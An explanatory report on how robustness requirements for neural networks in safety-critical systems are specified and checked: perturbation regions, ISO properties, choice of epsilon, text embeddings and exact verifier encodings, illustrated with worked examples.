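# Robustness of neural networks in safety-critical use: how it is specified and how it is assessed

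## What a robustness requirement says

A neural network is a mathematical function with parameters learned from examples. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of a camera image or sensor readings, and returns another list of numbers. In classification, the outputs are scores, one per class, and the system acts on the class with the highest score. Robustness is the ability of a network to keep its outputs acceptable when its inputs change. Engineers care about it most in safety-critical systems, such as cars that read traffic lights, aircraft that avoid other aircraft, and machines that interpret medical scans, where a wrong output can injure people. Before they put a network into such a system, they need a statement of the inputs on which it must work and evidence that it does. Assessors need this statement whether they try to prove that the network meets it, estimate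 how often the network fails, or search for failures.

A network with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, all numbers, is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$, and $f_i(x)$ is the score it gives to class $i$ on input $x$. Developers usually report its accuracy, the share of right answers on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Accuracy alone does not show that a network is safe. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera image of a red light that a network reports as green when one pixel is changed to green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real signs. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), light vandalism of a stop sign can make a vehicle miss it.

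The unaltered image could be in a test set and count as a success, but the altered version would almost certainly be absent, because there are too many possible images. An 8-bit colour image with $n$ pixels can take at most $256^{3n}$ values, according to ISO/IEC 24029-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks (ISO, 2023). For an image of only 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 72,000 digits. Accuracy is also an average, so a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may make all its mistakes in low evening sun. And test images tend to resemble training images more than they resemble the images the system receives in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study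 in Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light.

### The requirement in symbols

A requirement that goes beyond accuracy starts from a nominal input $x_0$, a reference input such as a recorded image for which the correct output is known. Around it lies the functional set $S(x_0)$, all the inputs on which the network must still do its job. The acceptable set $R(x_0)$ holds the outputs that count as doing the job. The requirement is then

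$$\text{for every } x \in S(x_0): \quad f(x) \in R(x_0).$$

The words "for every" separate this from accuracy: one bad input in $S(x_0)$ breaks the requirement, however many good ones surround it.

Researchers write the same robustness requirement in several notations. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a pair of predicates, one over inputs and one over outputs. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) states it as set inclusion, where the set of outputs the network produces from the input set must lie inside a safe set.

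For a classifier whose correct class at $x_0$ is $c$, the acceptable set contains every list of scores in which class $c$ comes first. Engineers can express this as a single number, the margin:

$$f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x) > 0.$$

The decision is correct when the margin is positive. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) points out that each comparison between two scores is a linear inequality, so the acceptable set is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces.

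Definitions differ in where $c$ comes from. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the true label, whereas *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the network give the same class at $x$ as it gave at $x_0$. A network that mistakes a red light for green, and keeps making that mistake for every small change to the picture, satisfies the second definition. Anyone who relies on such a result has to check separately that the network was right at $x_0$.

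"Functional set" is not a standard term. Other works use the term input region, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses perturbation set. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) refer to allowed perturbed inputs in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, and note that researchers have no consensus on what robustness to deliberate attack is. Some works also use "domain", but ISO reserves that word for all the inputs a network may meet, as does this report.

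### What must hold and what gets checked

Whether an input belongs to $S(x_0)$ depends on what it shows. For the red traffic light, the set contains every picture the camera might deliver of that scene, including pictures taken in drizzle, with a smeared lens, or from half a metre to the left, as long as the light is red and visible. Nobody can write that set down as a formula, so an assessor replaces it with a mathematically specified set, the perturbation region $P(x_0)$, and checks that $f(x)$ lies in $R(x_0)$ for every $x$ in $P(x_0)$. A common choice is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ under some measure of distance.

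Success on $P(x_0)$ guarantees that the network meets the requirement only if $P(x_0)$ contains all of $S(x_0)$. A failure on $P(x_0)$ violates the requirement only if the failing input lies in $S(x_0)$. In practice the two sets overlap but neither contains the other, so a network can succeed on $P(x_0)$ and still violate the requirement, or fail on $P(x_0)$ and still meet it.

Some inputs belong to $S(x_0)$ but not to $P(x_0)$. For example, turning the camera by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, so the new picture is far from the old one in pixel distance although it shows the same red light. A proof over a small norm ball does not cover such inputs. *PRoA* (2022) addresses these changes as "functional perturbations" (unrelated to "functional set"), which can change an image greatly in pixel distance while preserving shape, boundary and texture. Dreossi and colleagues likewise warn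 that perturbations which ignore context may fail to capture realistic inputs.

The opposite mismatch arises when $P(x_0)$ includes inputs for which the right answer has changed. Suppose the traffic light is red and so far away that its lit lamp covers one pixel, and $P(x_0)$ allows any single pixel to take any colour. The region then includes a valid picture of a green light. If the network answers "green" for that picture, the assessor has found a counterexample to the check but no fault in the network. A proof that the network answers "red" throughout the region would also prove that it gets this picture wrong.

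Enlarging $P(x_0)$ to fix the first mismatch tends to make the second worse. No formula removes this difficulty, because choosing the region takes human judgement. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists mainly from aerospace, rail and car companies, notes that even randomly generated perturbations depend on someone's choice of the metric, the magnitude and the structure the generator draws from, and that this choice only approximates the real phenomenon.

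### One nominal input or the whole domain

The requirements so far concern a single input $x_0$, so they describe local robustness. ISO gives the example of an image that a network correctly classifies as a car. The requirement may be that the network still classifies the image as a car after any rotation within 5 degrees. The guarantee does not cover other images in the dataset.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that designers would like to know about local robustness in all the relevant norm balls, but that the set of relevant balls has no formal characterisation. Assessors often estimate this set by the balls around the inputs of a test set. This brings back part of the problem with accuracy, because the balls are only a sample, with the same gaps as the test set, even when the result inside each ball is mathematically certain.

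Global robustness is a property that holds over all inputs in the domain. ISO considers it harder to specify unless each input number has its own meaning. For example, engineers can state the valid values of each input to an air traffic collision avoidance system, whereas a single pixel of a photograph has no such meaning on its own. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition of the term.

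No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition of robustness, which is local robustness at every input. If a network assigns different classes to two inputs, the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than $\epsilon$. The class must change across at least one of these steps, so the network is not locally robust at either end of that step. Only a network that assigns the same class to every input can satisfy the definition.

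One definition of global robustness that Wang and colleagues review limits changes in the scores rather than the class, so that whenever two inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, no score may differ by more than a tolerance $\tau$. Another adds a "no prediction" output to the classifier and requires a strip of inputs with that output between any two classes, so that inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other never receive two different real classes. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) requires only that a randomly drawn pair of close inputs, of the kind the real world generates, have at most a small probability of violating robustness. Delseny and colleagues use "global" more broadly, for the combined effect of several deviations, including design choices. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a network is globally robust unless its author gives the definition.

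### Classes, quantities and the four ISO properties

The acceptable set also depends on the task. A classifier has to output the same class. Requiring a regression network to output exactly the same quantity would usually be too strict, so the requirement sets a tolerance $\tau$ around $y_0$, the correct value at $x_0$: $|f(x) - y_0| \le \tau$. For example, if the correct distance to the runway is 1,000 metres, a landing aid's estimate of between 980 and 1,020 metres might be acceptable on a noisier version of the same image. This form works only if the true value stays the same. If the change to the input corresponds to the aircraft having moved 30 metres, the estimate should change too, and the requirement has to compare $f(x)$ with the true value at $x$.

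ISO/IEC 24029-2 groups such requirements under four properties and does not claim that the list is complete. All four refer to a domain, which is the set of possible inputs to the network, described by attributes of the environment. These attributes should have bounds. For example, the domain of a face-capture system might be limited to faces that measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and are more than 70 per cent visible.

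Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. For example, a classifier is stable over rotations of up to 5 degrees if it labels a car as a car at every angle in that range. An assessor can ask whether the output stays the same over a given domain of inputs (the closed form) or what the largest domain is over which it does (the open form). The criterion must apply to the whole domain, so success on a set of test images does not satisfy it.

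Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, and a requirement usually caps it with a threshold. An engineer might demand that a speed estimate shift by no more than 2 km/h when image brightness varies by up to 10 per cent. ISO considers the criterion especially suitable for regression. (A note under the definition describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative, which appears to be the wrong way round.)

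Relevance concerns how the inputs rank by their influence on the output. A requirement might be that the pixels with the most effect on the answer "vehicle" lie on the wheels. This goes beyond $f(x) \in R(x_0)$, since a network can give the right output for a bad reason. Freiesleben and Grote mention one that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays with the help of hooks at the edges of the images. Assessors are more likely to disagree about relevance than about the other properties. Two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable, and ISO suggests deciding in advance how to resolve conflicts, for instance by a vote.

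A reachability requirement applies when a network controls a system over many steps and its outputs affect its later inputs. The requirement specifies states that the system must avoid, or must reach, from a given set of starting states. For an aircraft collision avoidance network, the states to avoid are collisions. A sequence of advice may end in a collision even if each piece looks acceptable on its own, so checking single inputs is not enough. Checking reachability requires a model of how each action affects the next state of the environment. If that model includes chance, the result is a probability of reaching the specified states.

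### Any circumstances, or stated ones

General definitions of robustness are much broader than any of these properties. Wang and colleagues trace the idea that a robust AI system maintains its level of performance "under any circumstances" through drafts of several ISO standards. No assessment can test this, because nobody can list all the circumstances. ISO (2025) keeps the phrase in the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the part on statistical methods, but treats it as a general goal that covers several distinct properties. Under the draft, an organisation would document the intended domain and whether the claim concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or inputs from outside it. For a German speech recogniser, background noise is an example of an unusual condition inside the domain, and Austrian German is an example of an input from outside it.

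Freiesleben and Grote give the philosophical case for the narrower reading. On their account, a target is robust to a modifier if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, over a limited range of changes to the modifier. A target is rarely stable under every change to the modifier. When it is, they argue, the modifier does not affect it and its robustness is trivial. In the terms used above, the target is the network's output, the modifier is its input, the range is $P(x_0)$ and the tolerance is built into $R(x_0)$. A certified guarantee in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) is bounded in the same way. It states that no perturbation below a given magnitude can move the outcome outside a tolerance. An assessor can test such a claim and may find it false.

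Aviation software engineers use "robustness" in another sense. Delseny and colleagues report that DO-178C/ED-12C, the guidance for airborne software, defines it as the extent to which software continues "to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions". Test cases include invalid values, input failures and overflows in time-related functions. An altitude reading of minus 40,000 feet, for example, is abnormal, and the correct response may be to discard it and raise a flag. Stability instead requires the output to stay the same when an input, usually an ordinary one, changes slightly. A network can therefore pass every stability check around its nominal images and still behave badly when the camera fails.

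The formula can express both senses. An engineer can include the readings of a broken sensor in the set of inputs and "reject" in the acceptable set, provided that somebody can say which inputs are abnormal. For conventional software, the functional specification usually identifies them. Delseny and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify them for a task like pedestrian detection, where the input space is too large to specify and developers use machine learning because they cannot write the function down. They conclude that robustness must then cover unknown conditions as well as known ones, and for the unknown ones there is no $P(x_0)$ to check.

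## Choosing the region of perturbations to check

An assessor must turn each condition that the network has to withstand, such as camera noise, a tilted mount or a misspelt word, into a set $P(x_0)$ that a computer can process. Assessors build these sets from distances, formulas for particular changes such as rotation, groups of similar data, generative models and written descriptions of a scene.

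### Norm balls

According to *PRoA*, most verification methods consider only additive changes of limited size, which means that they check a norm ball:

$$P(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm measures the size of the change $v = x - x_0$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any input number, $\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$, so an $L_\infty$ ball lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$. An $L_2$ ball limits the total change, so a few pixels can change a lot or many pixels can change a little. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use $L_\infty$ in *Robustness Margin* because most verifiers (programs that try to prove a property for a whole region) can handle it.

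Norm balls suit faint noise that affects each pixel separately and attackers who can alter every pixel slightly, but they suit most other changes badly. For example, a longer exposure might brighten every pixel by 0.1 in a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The picture looks slightly paler, but the change has $L_\infty$ size 0.1 and $L_2$ size $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$.

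An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 contains the paler picture, along with every image in which each pixel separately moves up or down by 0.1. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ such images, and only two of them are uniform shifts. Nearly all the others show the scene covered in speckle, and some show it with a faint chessboard or a faint second picture on top, which no change of exposure would produce.

The $L_2$ ball of radius 10 contains the whole $L_\infty$ ball and also allows 100 pixels to go from black to white while the rest stay the same, since $\sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10$. Those pixels could form a 10 by 10 patch, which is enough to change a digit on a distant speed-limit sign. A network that fails somewhere in either ball may still work correctly with a longer exposure.

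### Rotation, brightness, contrast and blur

The alternative is to describe the change itself. Let $F_\theta$ be a function that transforms an image according to a setting $\theta$, and let $\Theta$ be the range of settings to cover. Then

$$P(x_0) = \{F_\theta(x_0) : \theta \in \Theta\}.$$

A brightness change is $F_b(x) = x + b$, with $b$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The region is then a line segment through $x_0$, and only one number varies instead of 10,000. A contrast change is $F_c(x) = m + c\,(x - m)$, where $m$ is the average brightness and $c$ might run from 0.8 to 1.2. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its parameter is the width of the neighbourhood. The parameter for rotation is the angle. Most rotated points land between pixels, so the function also needs an interpolation rule.

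*PRoA* calls all of these functional perturbations, and gives the example of a car's camera that shakes on a bumpy road and takes tilted or blurred pictures. The term comes from earlier work on attacks in which a single function changes all the features of an input, for instance by recolouring every pixel according to the same rule. *PRoA* drops the condition that the change be uniform across the image. Its definition is wide enough to include norm balls, since $\theta$ can be a list of 10,000 small numbers, one per pixel, that $F_\theta$ adds to the image. Rotation and brightness differ in practice because each has only one parameter, so the region contains only rotated or brightened versions of $x_0$.

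Such a region covers only the change that the engineer specified. A network may pass for every rotation up to 5 degrees, and separately for every brightness shift up to 0.1, yet fail on an image that is both rotated and brightened. Checking the combination requires a region with two parameters, and each further effect adds at least one more. The formula also simplifies the physical event. At dusk the light fades, shadows lengthen, sensor noise grows and headlights come on, but $x + b$ models only the fading light.

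*PRoA* assumes that no setting in $\Theta$ changes the label a person would give. Someone has to check this, because a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. Rotations also make verification computationally harder, because the rotated images trace a curve as the angle varies, and verifiers usually have to enclose that curve in a simpler shape. *PRoA* avoids this by sampling settings at random, which gives a probability of failure rather than a proof of robustness.

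### Regions taken from data

Balls and formulas both start from one nominal input. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, look instead for whole areas of the input space in which the right answer is likely to be constant. They start with all the inputs whose correct labels they know and group them with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters around $k$ centres. They set $k$ to the number of labels. If a cluster contains inputs with more than one label, they run the algorithm again inside it, and they continue until every cluster has a single label. In their toy example with stars and circles, two mixed clusters become five pure ones. Each cluster has a centroid, the average of its members. Because the outer parts of a cluster may lie where data are scarce and the true label may differ, Gopinath and colleagues do not extend the region to the farthest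 member. They use a ball whose radius $r$ is the average distance of the members from the centroid:

$$P = \{x : \|x - \text{centroid}\| \le r\}.$$

The data now determine the size of the region, so nobody has to choose an $\epsilon$ for each input. Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to images of handwritten digits and to a controller that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Some regions were completely safe, while others were safe only against particular wrong labels, which can be enough. For example, an engineer might require that a network that reads traffic lights never mistake green for red, but tolerate it mistaking green for yellow.

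The smaller radius lowers the risk of including inputs with another label but does not remove it. It also leaves out the members farthest from the centroid, so a proof for the region does not cover them. The centroid may not be a realistic input. For example, the average of several handwritten fours is a blurred image.

Generative models offer another way to learn the region from data. Such a model is a network trained on examples so that it can produce new ones. In a common design, which Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, describe, an encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$ and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from that list. Training makes the difference between $x$ and $D(E(x))$ small. An assessor can then vary the compressed version:

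$$P(x_0) = \{D(z) : \|z - E(x_0)\| \le r\}.$$

A small step in $z$ might move a car along its lane or make the road look wet, changes that nobody could write as a formula over pixels. But the model can generate only what it has learned, and its training data contain few examples of rare conditions, which often matter most for safety. Nothing ensures that the label stays the same as $z$ changes. The radius $r$ is also harder to interpret than $\epsilon$, because the numbers in $z$ have no physical units.

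### Requirements about what the scene contains

Engineers and lawyers write requirements in terms of vehicles and lanes rather than pixels. Mozumder and colleagues start from the requirement that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The "if" clause is the precondition, and the postcondition is that the acceleration is zero or less. The region is the set of all camera images that satisfy the precondition. It has no nominal input, and two images in it may differ in almost every pixel.

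RBT4DNN generates examples of the region instead of defining it, because nobody can define "in the same lane" over images of 900 by 256 pixels, given the variety of vehicles, lane markings, curves and light. It first labels the training images with a fixed vocabulary of terms such as "within 10 metres". For driving images, it does this with the help of a graph that records which vehicle is in which lane. It then fine-tunes a text-to-image model on the images that satisfy the precondition. The images this model generates are the tests, and any output of the tested network that violates the postcondition counts as a fault.

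The requirement comes from a section of Virginia's driving code that forbids following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made the precondition narrower than the law and the postcondition weaker, since it does not demand braking. Every violation of the requirement should therefore also violate the law, although a network that meets the requirement may still break the law. The choice of 10 metres undermines this aim at low speeds. They describe it as shorter than any distance under the code's rule of two to four seconds, but a car moving slower than 18 km/h covers less than 10 metres in two seconds. In a slow queue, a driver may properly pull forward with another car less than 10 metres ahead.

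The extra training was necessary because, when Mozumder and colleagues gave only the text of the precondition to Flux, a leading image generator, some pictures showed cars driving towards the camera or a camera at the wrong height. After the training, the images resembled the real ones. Over 23 requirements and four datasets, they report that the generated images "frequently" satisfy the precondition and can reveal faults. Images that don't satisfy it can cause false alarms. For example, a network that accelerates when the picture shows an empty lane should not be counted as failing. Because the method samples the region and has no formula for it, it produces a set of tests and cannot be used with a verifier.

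### How large epsilon should be

Ideally, the disturbance would determine the size of the norm ball. If a sensor never misreads a pixel by more than 3 of its 255 brightness steps, $\epsilon = 3/255$ covers its errors. Researchers more often fix a value in advance as an experimental setting, and tend to reuse values from earlier papers. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 0.012 is common. For traffic signs and small colour photographs, 8/255 is typical for adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs found by searching for its mistakes. Kielhöfer and colleagues point out that a well-founded choice requires knowledge of both the application and verification.

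With $\epsilon$ fixed, the usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the network gives the right answer throughout the ball. Which of two networks scores higher can depend on $\epsilon$, so a comparison at one value may not hold at another. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, compared a network called "net" with another called "relu_4_1024" on MNIST training images that each had classified correctly. At $\epsilon = 0.012$, "net" was robust on 100 per cent of its images and "relu_4_1024" on 93 per cent. At $\epsilon = 0.04$, the figures were 49 and 66 per cent.

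Bosman and colleagues propose reporting each image's critical epsilon, the largest perturbation size at which the network's answer provably stays correct, and examining the distribution of these values. To find an image's critical epsilon, they run a verifier on selected values from a list of 200 that ranges from 0.001 to 0.399. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, they record 0.003. They run two queries at a time, and the result of one can make the other unnecessary, because a proof for one size also covers every smaller size. Finding the value for one image and one network still took almost two hours on average.

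They did this for 12 simple MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and leaving out the images each network misclassified. This left 2,301 pairs of image and network. In 61 of them, the verifier ran out of time or memory on a query that mattered, so the recorded value may be well below the true one. The network with the highest median, "relu_4_1024", also had some quite fragile images, and a network's lowest value gave little indication of its median.

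For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical epsilons were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If this held generally, an engineer could measure a modest number of images and calculate the share that fails at any $\epsilon$. But the evidence is thin, because a statistical test merely failed to reject the log-normal distribution, and with at most 100 images per set such a test can miss moderate departures from it. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit the distribution.

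The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Images that were easy to disturb for one network tended to be easy to disturb for another, but the average rank correlation was only 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that two networks rank the images identically. For "net" and "relu_4_1024" on test images, the correlation was only 0.13. Fragility therefore depends on the network as well as the image, so an assessor cannot identify the easily disturbed images once and reuse them for every network.

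The method has so far worked well only on small networks. For one adversarially trained network that reads traffic signs, the verifier left queries unresolved on every image. The average gap between the largest $\epsilon$ proved safe and the smallest one with a known counterexample was 0.048, wider than the $\epsilon$ of 8/255 (about 0.031) used to train the network. Bosman and colleagues draw no general conclusions from the results on traffic signs and colour photographs.

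Kielhöfer and colleagues reduce the distribution to one number, which they call the robustness margin. The assessor chooses a tolerated share of failures $\sigma$, such as 0.05, and reads off the perturbation size $\epsilon_\sigma$ at which that share of images has failed:

$$P(\epsilon^* < \epsilon_\sigma) = \sigma,$$

where $\epsilon^*$ is the critical epsilon of a randomly chosen, correctly classified image. At $\sigma = 0.05$, "net" and "relu_4_1024" came out as equally robust. Kielhöfer and colleagues consider $\sigma$ easier to choose than $\epsilon$, because engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. That may be so, but somebody who knows the sensor still has to judge whether $\epsilon_\sigma$ is large enough to cover its noise. The margin also gives no indication of how fragile the worst 5 per cent are, and in a safety-critical system those images may matter most.

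### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A larger $\epsilon$ makes the requirement stricter, but beyond some point the requirement is wrong. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniformly grey picture. A network that classifies a 3 and an 8 correctly cannot be robust at that radius on both, because it would have to give the grey picture both labels. Smaller radii can also cause problems. At 0.3, which Bosman and colleagues used in one form of adversarial training on MNIST, white strokes can fade to 0.7 and new strokes with a brightness of 0.3 can appear on the black background, which may change how a person reads some digits.

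In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) changed MNIST images within the usual norm bounds, aiming to alter the digit, and asked people what they saw. When people assigned a changed image to another class, networks trained to be robust, including some with mathematical certificates, still gave the original answer. This failure, in which the output stays the same although the right answer has changed, is known as excessive invariance. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to it. Robust accuracy does not reveal this failure because it counts the unchanged answer as a success.

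One defence of norm balls is that their radius can vary between inputs. In DeepSafe each region has its own radius, and Gopinath and colleagues advise against searching for failures at the border between clusters with different labels, where a change of class may be legitimate. They also let users add constraints on which perturbations can occur in practice. A simpler rule would limit $\epsilon$ at each nominal input to half the distance to the nearest known input with another label, so that balls around inputs with different labels never overlap.

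This helps, but the distance between recorded examples overstates how far an image can change before its correct label changes. The nearest 8 in a dataset was written by someone else and may differ from a given 3 in hundreds of pixels, while two short strokes would turn that 3 into an 8. The image with the added strokes is not in any dataset, so rules based on known inputs don't account for it. Narrow regions defined by a specific change, such as a modest shift in brightness, avoid most of this problem because the change does not add strokes. If an attacker can alter pixels freely, a person still has to look at the altered images and decide what they show.

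### Text, where distance has no ready meaning

Any list of pixel values is a picture, but sentences are discrete, so adding 0.01 to a sentence has no obvious meaning. Language systems therefore use an embedding, a function $E$ that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and is supposed to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A classifier then works on the vectors. An assessor can check a norm ball around $E(s)$, the vector for a sentence $s$, but almost none of the vectors in the ball correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when $E$ places sentences with different meanings close together.

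Casadio and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when asked, so its classifier has to recognise the question however people phrase it. They drew an $L_\infty$ ball around each of 3,400 such questions and 989 requests for medical advice, and recorded two percentages. The first was the share of balls in which the verifier ERAN could prove that the classifier always gives the right class. The second was the share of newly generated variants of the sentences that fell inside at least one ball. These variants contained typing errors or altered words or, for the medical requests, were rephrasings.

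As a remedy they propose to build each region from sentences. They generate variants of a sentence $s$, embed them all, and take the smallest box that contains the resulting vectors:

$$P(s) = \{x : \min_k E(s_k)_j \le x_j \le \max_k E(s_k)_j \text{ for every coordinate } j\},$$

where $s_0 = s$ and $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the variants. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", six variants with a word deleted, repeated, moved or otherwise altered give seven points and one box. They also rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the boxes tighter.

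| Region around each sentence | Identity questions: regions proved | Identity questions: variants inside | Medical requests: regions proved | Medical requests: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Ball, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The proofs for the small balls are impressive but cover very little, since the balls around the medical requests contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. The larger balls contain many more variants, but ERAN could prove very few of them. For identity questions, the boxes have almost the same average volume as the larger balls, so the boxes' advantage there comes from their shape. The comparison favours the boxes somewhat, because the same kinds of alteration produced both the boxes and many of the variants used to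 judge them.

Adversarial training inside the boxes helped more. With Marabou, a more precise verifier, the share of boxes proved rose from 11.69 to 45.12 per cent for identity questions and from 61.57 to 82.24 per cent for medical requests. More than half the boxes around identity questions still had no proof, but this does not show that the classifier fails on real questions, because a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces.

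Boxes built from variants also depend on the variants keeping the original meaning, which the generators sometimes change. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the listener is human. They left negation out of the medical set because "no pain when straightening knee" and "pain when straightening knee" are different reports.

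Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend filtering the variants and also reporting the embedding error, which counts proved regions that contain a sentence of the wrong class. In a later experiment with filtered variants, including Vicuna's, they found such sentences in 3 of 3,400 regions for identity questions and in none of the 989 medical regions. The count can include only sentences that somebody has generated and labelled. How much an error matters depends on what the region is supposed to contain. In a region for questions about identity, a stray sentence makes the chatbot announce needlessly that it is a machine. If the region is supposed to contain harmless requests, a dangerous one could pass the safety filter because the network has been proved to classify everything in the region as harmless.

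## Proof over a whole region: how verifiers work

A verifier cannot run a network on every input in the perturbation region $P(x_0)$, because there are too many. For a classifier, it instead looks for the smallest value that the margin $m(x)$ takes in the region:

$$m^* = \min_{x \in P(x_0)} m(x).$$

If $m^*$ is positive, the network gives the right class throughout the region. With several rivals to the correct class $c$, a verifier can bound the difference $f_c - f_j$ for each rival $j$. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) merges this subtraction into the network's last layer. This helps because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out in the difference. Separate bounds on the two scores would allow for cases where it raises only one of them.

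Computing $m^*$ exactly is often too slow, so many verifiers instead compute bounds $L$ and $U$ such that $L \le m^* \le U$. The lower bound $L$ comes from reasoning about all the inputs in the region at once. The upper bound $U$ comes from running the network on particular inputs, since the smallest margin cannot exceed the margin at any input in the region. If $L > 0$, the verifier has a proof. If $U \le 0$, one of the inputs it ran is a counterexample. If $L \le 0 < U$, the verifier must tighten the bounds or stop without an answer.

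A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers reason about a simplified version of the network, and a counterexample for that version may not work on the real network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes an extra step to check whether it does. If it doesn't, the verifier refines its simplified version and tries again.

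### A network small enough to check by hand

The most common building block in verified networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: $\text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$. A unit is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns zero. Consider a network with two inputs and two such units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.1.$$

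The correct class scores $h_1$, and the only other class scores $h_2 + 0.1$. At the nominal input $(1, 0.5)$, the units return 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.9. If each input can move by up to 0.4, $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9. This region is an $L_\infty$ ball, which is a square in the plane.

Running the network at the four corners of the square gives margins of 0.1, 0.1, 1.4 and 1.7. No corner is a counterexample, and the smallest margin over the whole square is at most 0.1. This does not prove that the square contains no counterexample, because a ReLU network can have its smallest margin in the middle of a region.

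If each unit were always active or always inactive on the square, the network would be linear there and the problem would be easy. The input of the first unit, $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$, lies between 0.7 and 2.3, so that unit is always active and $h_1 = a_1$. All the difficulty comes from $h_2$, because the input of the second unit, $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$, lies between $-0.3$ and 1.3. That unit is called unstable because it is active for some inputs in the square and inactive for others.

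### Exact encodings

One way to get an exact answer is to encode the region, the network and the inequality $m \le 0$ as conditions for a general-purpose solver. If no values satisfy all the conditions, the network is robust over the region. If some do, their $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a counterexample.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) encoded each unit for such a solver as "if $a \ge 0$ then $h = a$, else $h = 0$". A simple solver has to consider both cases for every unit, so it may have to check $2^n$ combinations for $n$ units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues report that earlier tools of this kind handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

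Mixed-integer solvers handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe adds a switch $\delta$ for each unstable unit. For the second unit of the example, with its input between $-0.3$ and 1.3, the conditions are

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge a_2, \quad h_2 \le 1.3\,\delta, \quad h_2 \le a_2 + 0.3\,(1 - \delta), \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

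When $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $h_2 = a_2$, so the unit is active. When $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $h_2 = 0$, and the second then requires $a_2 \le 0$, so the unit is inactive. Together, the two cases describe the ReLU exactly.

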